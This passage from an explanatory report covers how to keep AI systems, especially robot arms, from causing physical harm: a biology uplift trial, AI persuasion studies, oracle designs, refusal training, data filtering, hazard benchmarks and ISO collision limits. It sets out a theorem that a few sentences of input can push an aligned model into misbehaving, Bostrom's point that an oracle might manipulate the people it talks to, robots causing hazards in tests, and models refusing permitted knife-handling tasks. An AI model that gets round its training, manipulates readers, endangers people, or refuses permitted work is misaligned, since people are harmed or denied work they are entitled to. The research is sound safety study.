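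Researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. One group of 76 had internet access with AI tools blocked. The other 77 had internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content.

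The tasks modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence, although the participants made only a type widely used in gene therapy. The three core steps were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. The participants received no instructions and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

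Four people with AI help (5.2 percent) and five with the internet alone (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI help cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned the trial for success rates of 40.4 percent with AI and 18.8 percent without. At the rates they saw, it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but it can't show that there was no benefit.

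Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence. They estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

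The models often gave bad advice, especially about which pieces of DNA to choose. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People who used the models more were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Novices also struggle to get good answers out of a capable model. Hindustan Times compares scores on a test of practical problem-solving in virology. Human experts averaged 22 percent on portions of the test, novices with AI help scored 28 percent, and recent models working alone scored 55 to 61 percent, about twice the novices' score. Tests with inexperienced users may therefore greatly underestimate what experienced users could do with a model.

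The age of the models also matters. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last weeks of the trial. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' transcripts in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice. In their comparison, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way of joining them, while a 2026 model gets both right. The low success rate therefore came partly from errors that developers can fix, not only from the novices' lack of practice. Only another trial could show whether novices with a 2026 model would finish the sequence more often.

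Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* against treating inexperience in the laboratory as a safeguard, because they believe the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. The trial gives them some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells without AI. But Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and tested the tasks separately. Someone working alone would have to obtain everything and carry out the whole sequence, so even a participant who completed the tasks was some way from being able to cause an outbreak.

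In their trial, Hong and colleagues could use a harmless virus to measure dangerous assistance because growing cells and assembling DNA, which an attacker would also need to do, are routine tasks in medical research. A model that gave better advice on these tasks would help both an honest student and a would-be attacker.

### Persuasion by text

A harmful plan may also depend on persuading people who would not otherwise take part. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In one, AI systems shifted opinions on British political issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did. In another, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average donation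 by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI seems to have gained its advantage by writing more, and faster. It wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The effect on opinions also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again, typically ten months later.

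Giving away part of a bonus is very different from helping to injure someone, and the participants had volunteered for paid surveys. The finding most relevant to physical harm is that they could hardly tell when the AI was wrong. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, which is worrying if a chatbot gives confident but mistaken advice about medicines.

### An AI that only answers questions

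If an AI system can act only through text, a developer might try to control that text tightly. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which acts in the world only by answering questions. They considered a future AI far more intelligent than people, with goals that might be flawed, and concluded that such an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be dangerous.

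An oracle has no motors, bank account or power to send messages, so it can only affect the physical world through a person. This makes it much less useful. It can explain how to chop a carrot but can't chop one, and it can't brake a car to prevent a crash because the driver wouldn't have time to read its answer. Haider reports Bostrom's view that isolating an AI completely could sacrifice its benefits, while even a minimal channel of communication might let it manipulate the people outside.

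Restricting an AI to answering questions protects people only if the reader can recognise a harmful answer. A pharmacist can check a suggested dose against a reference book. But people would use the kind of oracle that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom describe mostly for questions they could not work out themselves, where they are poorly placed to spot a harmful answer. Asking only for answers that people can check makes the oracle safer but gives up its most valuable answers.

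*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong, 2017) proposes two designs that restrict the oracle further. One is a low-bandwidth oracle, which may send only a small amount of information, for instance by choosing from a short list of answers. If the list has eight answers, engineers can review them all beforehand. They could not review every possible reply of 294 words, the average length of the AI's replies in the persuasion experiments, because even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁸⁸² strings of that length. However, somebody has to think of the answers on the short list first, and these may include one that could lead to harm, such as "increase the dose".

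The other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the system's incentive to manipulate its readers. Its developers reward it only when a device has erased the answer before anyone could read it, so the oracle gains nothing from a reader's reaction. The developers then need another way to check whether the answer was right. They can check a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall by waiting a day, but the method doesn't suit a plan that can be judged only after somebody follows it.

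Neither design stops a user from connecting an oracle to something that acts. A programmer could write software that sends the oracle the question "What should the arm do next?" ten times a second and passes each answer to the kitchen arm's motors. The oracle would then be controlling a knife, even though it only answers questions.

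## Training a model to refuse and removing dangerous knowledge

Since users can connect a model to almost anything, a developer may try to make the model itself harmless. The developer can train it to decline dangerous requests, which changes how it tends to respond, or keep dangerous knowledge out of its training, which limits what it can do.

### How training produces a refusal

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving a probability to every possible next token and picking one. In the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, it learns to predict a huge body of text that includes recipes, crime novels and chemistry textbooks. After this stage, it can continue a dangerous text about as readily as a harmless one.

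Developers then train the model on preferences. People, or other models, compare possible answers, and the developer adjusts the model so that the preferred answers become more probable. If a user asks for help with injuring someone, the preferred answer is a refusal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists several methods for this. One gives each answer a reward, a number for how much people like it, and penalises the model for moving far from its original probabilities. The best possible result under this method has a simple form:

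p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

Here x is the request, y is an answer, r is the reward, λ is the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Suppose the original model was equally likely to give a dangerous answer and a refusal, and the refusal's reward is higher by 10λ. After training, the refusal is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as probable as the dangerous answer. But the dangerous answer is still possible, because no finite reward can reduce a positive probability to zero.

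A real model only approximates this formula, but experiments also suggest that its abilities survive further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier paper in which Jain and colleagues found that such training usually adds a thin "wrapper" and leaves the underlying abilities mostly unchanged. So if the kitchen arm's model learns to refuse an order to stab a guest, it still has whatever skill with a knife it had before.

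### A theorem about the behaviour that remains

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, some input can make a behaviour likely even if its probability is otherwise one in 22,000, or one in a billion.

They score every sentence for a given behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of two parts:

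P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is an ill-behaved source of text, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before the model receives any input. The theorem assumes that α is above zero and that P₋ has an average score of γ or lower, where γ is negative, whatever the input. It also assumes that the two parts stay distinguishable. If P₋ writes a text, each new sentence must favour P₋ over P₊ as its likely source by an average factor of more than e^β, however long the text already is. Then for any small number ε there is an input, with a length in sentences of

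(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4),

after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε.

The input is evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. If β is 5, each sentence typical of the ill-behaved part multiplies that part's odds by about 150. Training that makes α a million times smaller therefore adds fewer than three sentences to the input needed to make the model misbehave. Having the model write 100 answers and choosing the best-behaved one adds less than one sentence.

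Wolf and colleagues estimated that for Llama, a family of language models from Meta, log(1/α) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives an input of two to seven sentences. In their experiment, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained on preferences switched to the unwanted behaviour after about three sentences. Nobody can extract the real P₋ from a model, so they used a second model, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in. The behaviours they tested were also mild compared with physical harm, and the main one was a lack of agreeableness.

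The theorem does not apply if α is exactly zero, which is one reason to remove an ability rather than discourage it. It also does not apply if the two parts become similar too quickly as the text gets longer, or if the ill-behaved part starts behaving well after some inputs. It covers only a fixed model whose behaviour changes through its input. The proof does not show that a system would fail if its developer capped the length of the input or added a separate program to check the output.

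The theorem also concerns how bad a sentence is, not whether it is correct. An input that gets a model to describe a poison does not teach it chemistry it never learned. The theorem does not estimate how often such inputs occur in ordinary use, and someone with a harmless request is unlikely to write one by accident. For models that fit its assumptions, the theorem rules out a guarantee that no input will ever produce bad output, but such output could still be very rare among ordinary users.

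*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that despite this kind of training, language models directing robots have carried out harmful acts when users prompted them to.

### Ordinary instructions in a dangerous room

Refusal training helps only if the model detects the danger, and the wording of a request doesn't always reveal it. For example, "Put the pan in my hands" is a harmless request when the pan is cold but a dangerous one when the pan has just come off the hob.

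Google DeepMind treats making robots act safely as a separate problem from refusing dangerous requests in conversation. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) explains that the company's robot models inherit the safety training of the Gemini language models they are built on, which covers what they say to people. Acting safely also requires what *Gemini Robotics 1.5* calls semantic safety, which means respecting many common-sense constraints. For example, a robot should recognize that a box may be too heavy to lift or that someone may slip on a spilled drink.

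The way robots learn to move adds to the difficulty. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), most vision-language-action models learn by imitation. Training makes a model more likely to repeat the movement a human demonstrator made in the same situation. A robot learns to pour tea from demonstrators who poured it, but if none of them ever stopped because a child had reached for the cup, the robot has no example of stopping to imitate.

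A robot can also finish a task correctly and leave a danger behind. *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is told to "cook some food" and does so, but leaves a fire hazard. Its proposed definition of safe planning therefore covers the final state of the room as well as every action.

Researchers measure these failures with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) tested agents that plan household tasks in a simulator. Li and colleagues report that its 750 tasks cover ten types of hazard, and that the most cautious agent rejected only 10 percent of the hazardous tasks. A better language model improved the plans but had little effect on the agents' awareness of danger.

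### Recognising a hazard in words and in pictures

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test whether a model understands physical danger. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first one, along with a way to generate "constitutions", written rules that steer a robot's behaviour. The models' answers matched the desired ones in at most 84.3 percent of cases, a rate they reached with generated rules. These worked better than rules written by people or no rules.

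*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the ASIMOV benchmark built from the records of about 100 American hospitals. One scenario describes a three-year-old who has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The model has to name the most likely injury, judge its severity, and predict what would happen if a robot took a certain action, such as telling the grandmother. The benchmark has 319 text scenarios and 287 short generated videos, and human raters provided the answers.

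The best models of September 2025 named the right injury in 92.3 percent of the text scenarios. They were less reliable at judging how an action would affect the risk, with a top score of 74 percent. Their accuracy was also lower when a developing danger was shown on video instead of described in text. The gap was 27 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.

For the videos, the models also had to identify the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A hand moving at two metres per second travels a metre and a half in that time, so a robot arm that reacted this late would often fail to prevent the injury.

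Another test gave the models a robot's physical limits. In one case, the robot could lift 10 kilograms with one arm and 20 with both, and the user asked it to point to the objects it could safely lift. Depending on the model, between 38.6 and 75 percent of answers included an object that broke the stated limit. More time to reason and extra training on such problems both reduced the errors. But the small, fast models that suit a robot's own computer generally did worse than the large ones.

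These models are now more than a year old. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. Hansen and Xu report "significant gains" for the planning model Gemini Robotics ER 2 on tests of following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. In the model's documentation, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind still tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including any work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

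### What the newest models do with a robot arm

A model that correctly identifies a hazard on a test may still cause it while doing a task. Zhu and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with RoboRisk, a benchmark of 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks on a real robot arm. General-purpose models controlled the arm directly.

Some of the instructions are dangerous in themselves, such as putting a phone in water. In other tasks the instruction is harmless but the obvious way to carry it out is not. The robot has to put a cup on a coaster, for example, when a laptop stands between the two. Elsewhere the danger appears partway through, as when a cat jumps into the basket in which the robot is about to put a dumbbell, or depends on something the user said earlier. The share of runs with harm, without the extra safety checks that Zhu and colleagues also tried, was:

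| Model | Simulation (276 runs) | Real robot (13 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9 percent | 2 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 percent | 2 runs |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18 percent | 5 runs |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No test | 3 runs |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61 percent | No test |
| Grok 4.7 | No test | 10 runs |

Few of these failures involved an attacker. One group of tasks included attempts to mislead the robot, but these attempts caused only one failed run among the models other than the two weakest, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7. The models did poorly on tasks that required a safer route or method. For instance, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk directly over a power strip. Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round, and Gemini 4 Argon kept moving a knife above a hand that had entered the target basket.

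Zhu and colleagues count potential as well as actual harm, and they include cases where nobody gets hurt, such as a wet phone, so these figures are not injury rates. They also deliberately chose hazardous tasks, and a robot in an ordinary kitchen would meet such situations less often. Part of the harm from the two weakest models came from clumsy movement, which better judgement would not fix. With only 13 runs, two failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 45 percent, even if the tasks were a random sample.

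The models could also be too cautious. In two of the real-robot tasks, the arm had to move a cleaver around a person's hand or pass someone a small knife. The four strongest models never completed either task safely, and in many runs they did not begin. In simulation, the two GPT models among them rarely declined such tasks. A commercial robot-control service, the Dream API, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs on a smaller set of tasks, but this was partly because it often did not do the task. It completed the task safely in only 28 percent of the runs, and after a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it would not put down a plate.

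### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Developers can try to keep a model from learning dangerous information, so that safety doesn't depend on the model refusing to share it. They can do this by filtering, which means removing documents on a dangerous subject from the training data before pretraining begins.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with facts related to biological weapons, choosing ones harmless enough for an open experiment. They trained several language models from scratch, each on either the full data or a filtered version. The models had 6.9 billion adjustable numbers each, which is small for a language model, and were not as good as others of their size.

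The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which included words such as "pathogen". The strict version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. A milder version differed only in the final stage, where a second model checked the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share removed in that stage to 4.96 percent. Filtering used less than one percent of the computing power needed for training.

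The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on a test without the usual clues of a multiple-choice exam. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability outside biology, including in reading comprehension and everyday physical common sense, but they warn that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests do not detect. The strict filter is also crude, since it may remove a paper on preventing infections because it mentions pathogens.

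The gap in the models' knowledge lasted much longer than safeguards added after pretraining usually do. Further training can typically undo those safeguards within a few hundred steps, or small adjustments to the model. The filtered models still resisted relearning the knowledge after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either. Circuit breaking, a rival method that scrambles a finished model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working.

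This is good evidence that the removal is durable, but not that it is permanent. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 300 million tokens is not very much, and their own retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. They think the main obstacle to restoring the knowledge may be finding good enough text. They also could not test whether a far more capable model would infer the missing facts from its remaining knowledge of biology.

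The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that an expert could answer from memory and anyone else could answer with the summary of a certain research paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so a model that can search the web may look up what its developer left out. Circuit breaking helped when the researchers supplied the text, but no combination of defences worked when they also trained the model further.

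This weakness matters most if a person can find the right paper but needs the model to understand it. A developer can also use the weakness deliberately, by giving everyone the same model but connecting it to a restricted library only for vetted researchers.

### Knives, heat and heavy objects

Filtering training data suits knowledge that is precise and comes from a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why it worked for specialised biology, while other researchers had mixed results when they filtered out toxic text to make models better behaved. A tendency to be rude or to go along with a harmful request does not depend on any particular fact, so there is no small set of documents to remove.

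Most of the ways a kitchen robot could injure someone depend on common knowledge, such as that knives cut and hot oil burns. This knowledge appears in recipes, novels, news reports and instruction manuals. A filter that removed every document from which a model could learn it would remove much of what the robot needs to cook. The robot would also soon relearn it by seeing the knife, the carrot and the hand through its camera, much as the filtered models got the missing summaries from the researchers' prompts.

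Making a biological weapon requires many pieces of unusual knowledge, and a gap in any of them may stop the attempt. But a robot arm can cut a finger with the same motion it uses to cut carrots, so that harm requires no special knowledge.

Lacking knowledge about hazards can even make a robot more dangerous. Passing Jindal and colleagues' tests requires knowledge that pills can poison a child and that a heavy box can fall on someone. A robot whose model lacked knowledge of burns could still carry a pan of hot oil across the kitchen, but it would have no basis for keeping the pan away from a toddler.

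## Limits on force, speed and energy

A robot's model may fail to detect a hand, but the mistake will do little damage if the robot is too weak and slow to injure anyone. Physical limits depend less on the AI than any other protection an engineer can choose. The engineer has to find out how hard a blow people can take, then build a machine that can't hit harder than that but can still do useful work.

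### Weak motors, light arms and fences

A weak motor limits how hard a robot arm can push, but not necessarily how hard it can hit, because even a gentle push adds energy for as long as the arm keeps moving. If a motor pushes an arm with a force of 20 newtons, about the weight of two litres of water, the arm gains 10 joules of energy over half a metre, which is enough for a painful blow. The engineer therefore also has to limit the arm's speed, for example with gears that can turn the joint only slowly. A lighter arm carries less energy at the same speed, and rounded edges spread the force over more skin.

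Padding absorbs part of the force of a collision. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,250 collision measurements on three robot arms, with and without a soft cover. In short collisions, the padding reduced the force by about 40 percent. One of the arms, an ordinary industrial robot weighing about 255 kilograms, would have kept pushing after it hit someone, so padding alone would not have made it fit to work beside people. It also needed the sensor inside the cover, which triggered a stop.

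A mechanical stop is a solid block that keeps a joint from turning too far, so it limits where the arm can go, while a fence limits where people can go. Neither reduces the force of a collision. For instance, a stop could keep the kitchen arm's blade above the chopping board, but a cook could still put a hand in the blade's path.

The main international standard for the robots themselves is ISO 10218-1, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The 2025 edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers both mechanical stops and limits set in software. A software limit may work very well, but unlike a physical limit, it depends on a computer that could fail or receive the wrong settings.

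The 2025 edition also introduced two classes of robot, with different requirements for safety functions such as emergency stops. Class I is for low-power robots, and the standard includes a test of the maximum force a Class I arm can exert. The test measures the arm alone, so it doesn't cover a knife in the gripper.

### How much contact people can take

The most widely used limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, which ISO published in 2016 for robots that work beside people. Zanella and colleagues report that ISO carried these limits over unchanged into ISO 10218-2:2025, its standard for complete robot installations.

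Researchers first took limits from published injury data, according to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a web page from DGUV, Germany's statutory accident insurers. A team at the University of Mainz then measured when pain begins in 100 healthy adults. They slowly pressed a small, angular plunger against the skin at 29 places on the body until the pressure became painful.

The onset of pain is a cautious limit because injury usually takes more force. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) cites early findings that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the pain limit. Researchers can also ethically measure pain in volunteers, whereas much of the data on injury comes from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents.

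Slow-pressing tests don't show how people respond to a quick bump. For contacts shorter than half a second, ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice the slow limit on most of the body, but makes no such allowance for the skull, forehead or face. Behrens and colleagues compared the two kinds of contact on 112 people, using a slow press and a swinging pendulum. The limits they calculated for impacts averaged 1.8 times those for slow pressing with a blunt surface, and 2.8 times with a smaller, harder one. Doubling the limit is therefore reasonable on average, but at one place on the body the ratio for blunt contact was only 1.1.

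### From a pain limit to a speed limit

A robot's maker can limit its speed, but the robot can't directly control the force of a collision. To relate speed to force, engineers use a simple model in which a robot of mass m_R moves at speed v towards a stationary body part of mass m_H. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the flesh.

When the two touch, the robot slows down, the body part starts to move, and the spring compresses. The compression is greatest when both are moving at the same speed, v*. Their total momentum has not changed, so:

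m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v*

The moving masses now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision. The spring has stored the difference:

½ m_R v² − ½ (m_R + m_H) v*² = ½ μ v², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

The quantity μ, called the reduced mass, is always smaller than either of the two masses. A spring that pushes back with force F stores an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit F:

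v = F/√(μk)

A robot may move faster if it is lighter, if the flesh it could hit is softer, or if the pain limit is higher. Zanella and colleagues point out that it doesn't matter whether the robot then bounces off, because the force has already peaked.

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, worked this out for a blow to the chest from an arm with 23.9 kilograms of moving parts. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the moving mass plus the full load, so an empty arm has an m_R of 11.95 kilograms. For the chest, m_H is 40 kilograms and k is 25,000 newtons per metre. The pressure limit for a short impact is 240 newtons per square centimetre, which comes to 240 newtons if the contact area is one square centimetre. The reduced mass is then 9.2 kilograms, and the speed limit is:

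v = 240/√(9.2 × 25,000) ≈ 0.50 metres per second

At that speed, the chest absorbs 240²/(2 × 25,000), or about 1.15 joules, roughly the energy of a small apple after a one-metre fall.

Svarny and colleagues ran the arm at 0.42 metres per second when someone was close, which left a small margin. The same arm moved at up to 1 metre per second when nobody was near, so only software kept it under the limit around people. A physical limit would require motors or gears that could not move the arm any faster, and the arm would then be slow in an empty room too.

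The speed limit also depends on the robot's load. If an arm of the same weight held 10 kilograms, m_R would rise to 21.95 kilograms and the limit would fall to about 0.40 metres per second. The contact area matters far more. If the arm touched the chest with the tip of a blade, over one square millimetre, the same pressure limit would allow only 2.4 newtons, and the formula would give a speed limit of 5 millimetres per second. At that speed, a knife would take six seconds to cut through a carrot three centimetres thick.

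The blade calculation applies the formula well outside the conditions in which it has been tested. The plunger in the pain tests had rounded edges and a face of about two square centimetres, and a blade cuts skin rather than just compressing it. According to Behrens and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow sharp shapes on the surface of such robots. Keeping to 5 millimetres per second therefore doesn't guarantee that a blade won't cut someone, but the figure does show that a limit designed for blunt contact is of little use for a robot that holds a knife.

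### Hitting a hand on a table

A robot can trap a person's hand against a table. *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) calculates speed limits for this case with the UR10e robot arm. It treats the hand as immovable, with infinite mass, so the reduced mass μ equals the robot's 15 kilograms. With a force limit of 140 newtons and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the arm may move at up to 0.13 metres per second. If the arm strikes the hand but doesn't keep it trapped, the force limit doubles, which raises the speed limit to 0.26 metres per second.

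They then compared the formula with 934 measured impacts from the UR10e and a second arm. The force varied by more than 100 percent depending on where in its workspace the arm struck, and was generally lower far from the base or high above it. The formula doesn't include position, so it overestimated the force in some places and seriously underestimated it in others. An installer who relied on the formula alone could make the robot needlessly slow or let it exceed the force limit.

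In these tests the UR10e never kept the measuring device trapped, because its controller made the arm bounce back. At one position, the arm could therefore move at 0.36 metres per second and stay within the higher limit. That is nearly three times the speed the formula allows for a trapped hand. But if the controller ever failed to react correctly, the arm could trap a hand at a speed that is acceptable only for a brief bump.

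Padding lets a robot move faster without relying on a controller. In their later study of soft covers, Svarny and colleagues extended the formula to include the energy a pad absorbs. For a pad that can compress by 16 millimetres, the UR10e's limit for a trapped hand rises from 0.13 to 0.26 metres per second. The pad can absorb about 0.38 joules, nearly three times the 0.13 joules the pain limit allows in the hand. The calculation assumes that the pad, not a bare part of the robot, hits the hand.

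### Differences between people

Contact within the limits can still hurt. According to Behrens and colleagues, the limits for slow pressing with a small, hard surface correspond to the 75th percentile of measured pain thresholds. About three out of four people in the tested group would therefore feel pain at the limit.

Pain thresholds also vary widely, even among healthy young men. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32. When the striking surface was rounded, the force that first hurt the upper arm ranged from 134 to 509 newtons. Behrens and colleagues estimate from a statistical model that men's thresholds for blunt pressure on the breastbone are about 1.9 times women's. The limits they propose assume a workforce that is 70 percent male, so a workplace with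 more women might need lower limits.

None of these studies tested children. Behrens and colleagues included only people of working age and excluded those with health conditions that could cause complications. ISO 10218-1 is meant for industrial workplaces and doesn't apply where the public or people of all ages have access. A manufacturer therefore can't use these limits to show that the kitchen arm is safe around a toddler or a frail grandparent.

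Measurements differ between studies. For an impact on the upper arm, ISO/TS 15066 allows 300 newtons. Han and colleagues found a 75th percentile of 272 newtons with a rounded surface and 168 with a narrower wedge, while Behrens and colleagues found 115. Some of the difference arises because Behrens and colleagues strapped the arm in place and used a smaller contact surface than Han and colleagues' rounded one. Han and colleagues also say that the ISO figure reflects the onset of injury rather than pain.

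The gap is even larger for pressure. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz test on 11 people. For the abdomen, they estimated that 90 percent of people would feel pain at 49 newtons per square centimetre, compared with 335 in the Mainz data. They doubt the Mainz figure because it would imply a total force of roughly 335 newtons, while the Mainz team reported 36. Eleven people are too few to settle the matter, but another study with 90 men gave values much closer to those of Behrens and colleagues.

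These differences greatly affect the speed limit. For an impact on the breastbone with a small, hard surface, Behrens and colleagues propose a limit of 80 newtons per square centimetre. Using this value instead of 240 in the chest example lowers the permitted speed from 0.50 to 0.17 metres per second. According to the DGUV page, the next revision of the standards will take newer results into account, so a robot that meets the current limits may not meet the revised ones.

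Limits for the head and neck are even harder to set. The doctors advising Behrens and colleagues ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a blow there could damage vital nerves. The proposed neck limits are therefore estimates, made by multiplying the temple values by 1.2. In their work on the chest example, Svarny and colleagues interpreted ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any contact between a moving robot and the head, so their robot had to stop before a head came near.

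### Too much caution and too little

Zanella and colleagues examined how the assumptions behind the formula change the speed limit. They used a Franka Emika Panda, a light research arm, with no tool or load. For each part of the body, they first calculated an average limit under favourable assumptions. The person could move away freely, and the calculation used the arm's actual effective mass, which depends on its posture and direction of movement. They then made the assumptions more cautious. In metres per second, the limits work out as follows:

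| Body part | Person can move away, actual robot mass | Person may be trapped, ISO estimate of robot mass | As before, but any contact might be with the face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand or fingers | 2.21 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Lower leg | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The hand has the highest limit in the first column partly because it is light and moves away easily when struck, but it loses most of this advantage if trapped. In the last column, the robot can't tell which part of the body it might hit, so it has to treat every contact as a blow to the face. Many factories work this way because they can't track people reliably or don't want to pay for the equipment. At 0.10 metres per second, an arm needs ten seconds to move one metre, compared with less than half a second at the highest speed in the table.

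Two other assumptions are often too cautious. Tables of force limits usually assume a contact area of no more than one square centimetre, although a rounded robot may touch a person over a larger area. In this model, doubling the area doubles the permitted speed. Some researchers also require the robot's entire kinetic energy to stay below what the flesh can absorb. This limit is right for a trapped person but too strict for someone who can step back, because some of the energy then goes into moving the person.

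Other assumptions aren't cautious enough. For a trapped body part, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit but still uses a formula that assumes the body part can move away. It gives the forearm an effective mass of 2 kilograms, and the ISO estimate for the Panda robot is about 5.5 kilograms. With these masses, treating a trapped forearm as free to move would allow almost twice the correct speed. Zanella and colleagues found that this error was largest for the neck, hands and arms. The ISO estimate of the robot's effective mass can also be too low in some postures, which makes the speed limit too high.

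The formula also covers contact only up to the moment of greatest force. A heavy robot still has energy left after that and may keep pushing the person, who could stumble and hit their head on a worktop even though the contact with the robot met every limit. The model does not cover long or repeated contact either. Helping a robot carry a table all day, for example, may strain muscles and joints without any painful collision.

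The same robot can be far too slow around someone's chest and too fast around a trapped hand. Zanella and colleagues recommend tracking people and adapting the limits to what the robot might hit, which could let the robot move more than ten times as fast in some situations. The protection would then depend on cameras and software recognising a hand or face in time. A fixed limit of 0.10 metres per second avoids this dependence, but it wastes a lot of time.

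### Hot, sharp and falling loads

Limits on contact cover only the impact itself. If the kitchen arm spills a pan of hot oil on someone, the severity of the burn hardly depends on the arm's speed. A litre of oil at 180 degrees Celsius gives off roughly 250,000 joules of heat as it cools to 40 degrees, compared with the 1.15 joules of mechanical energy in the chest example. ISO 10218-1 doesn't cover robots that handle inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal or acids.

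A heavy load is dangerous if the robot drops it. A five-kilogram pot that falls one metre gains about 49 joules of kinetic energy, however slowly the arm was carrying it. The maker can limit this risk by giving the arm a gripper too weak to lift the pot, but then a person has to lift it.

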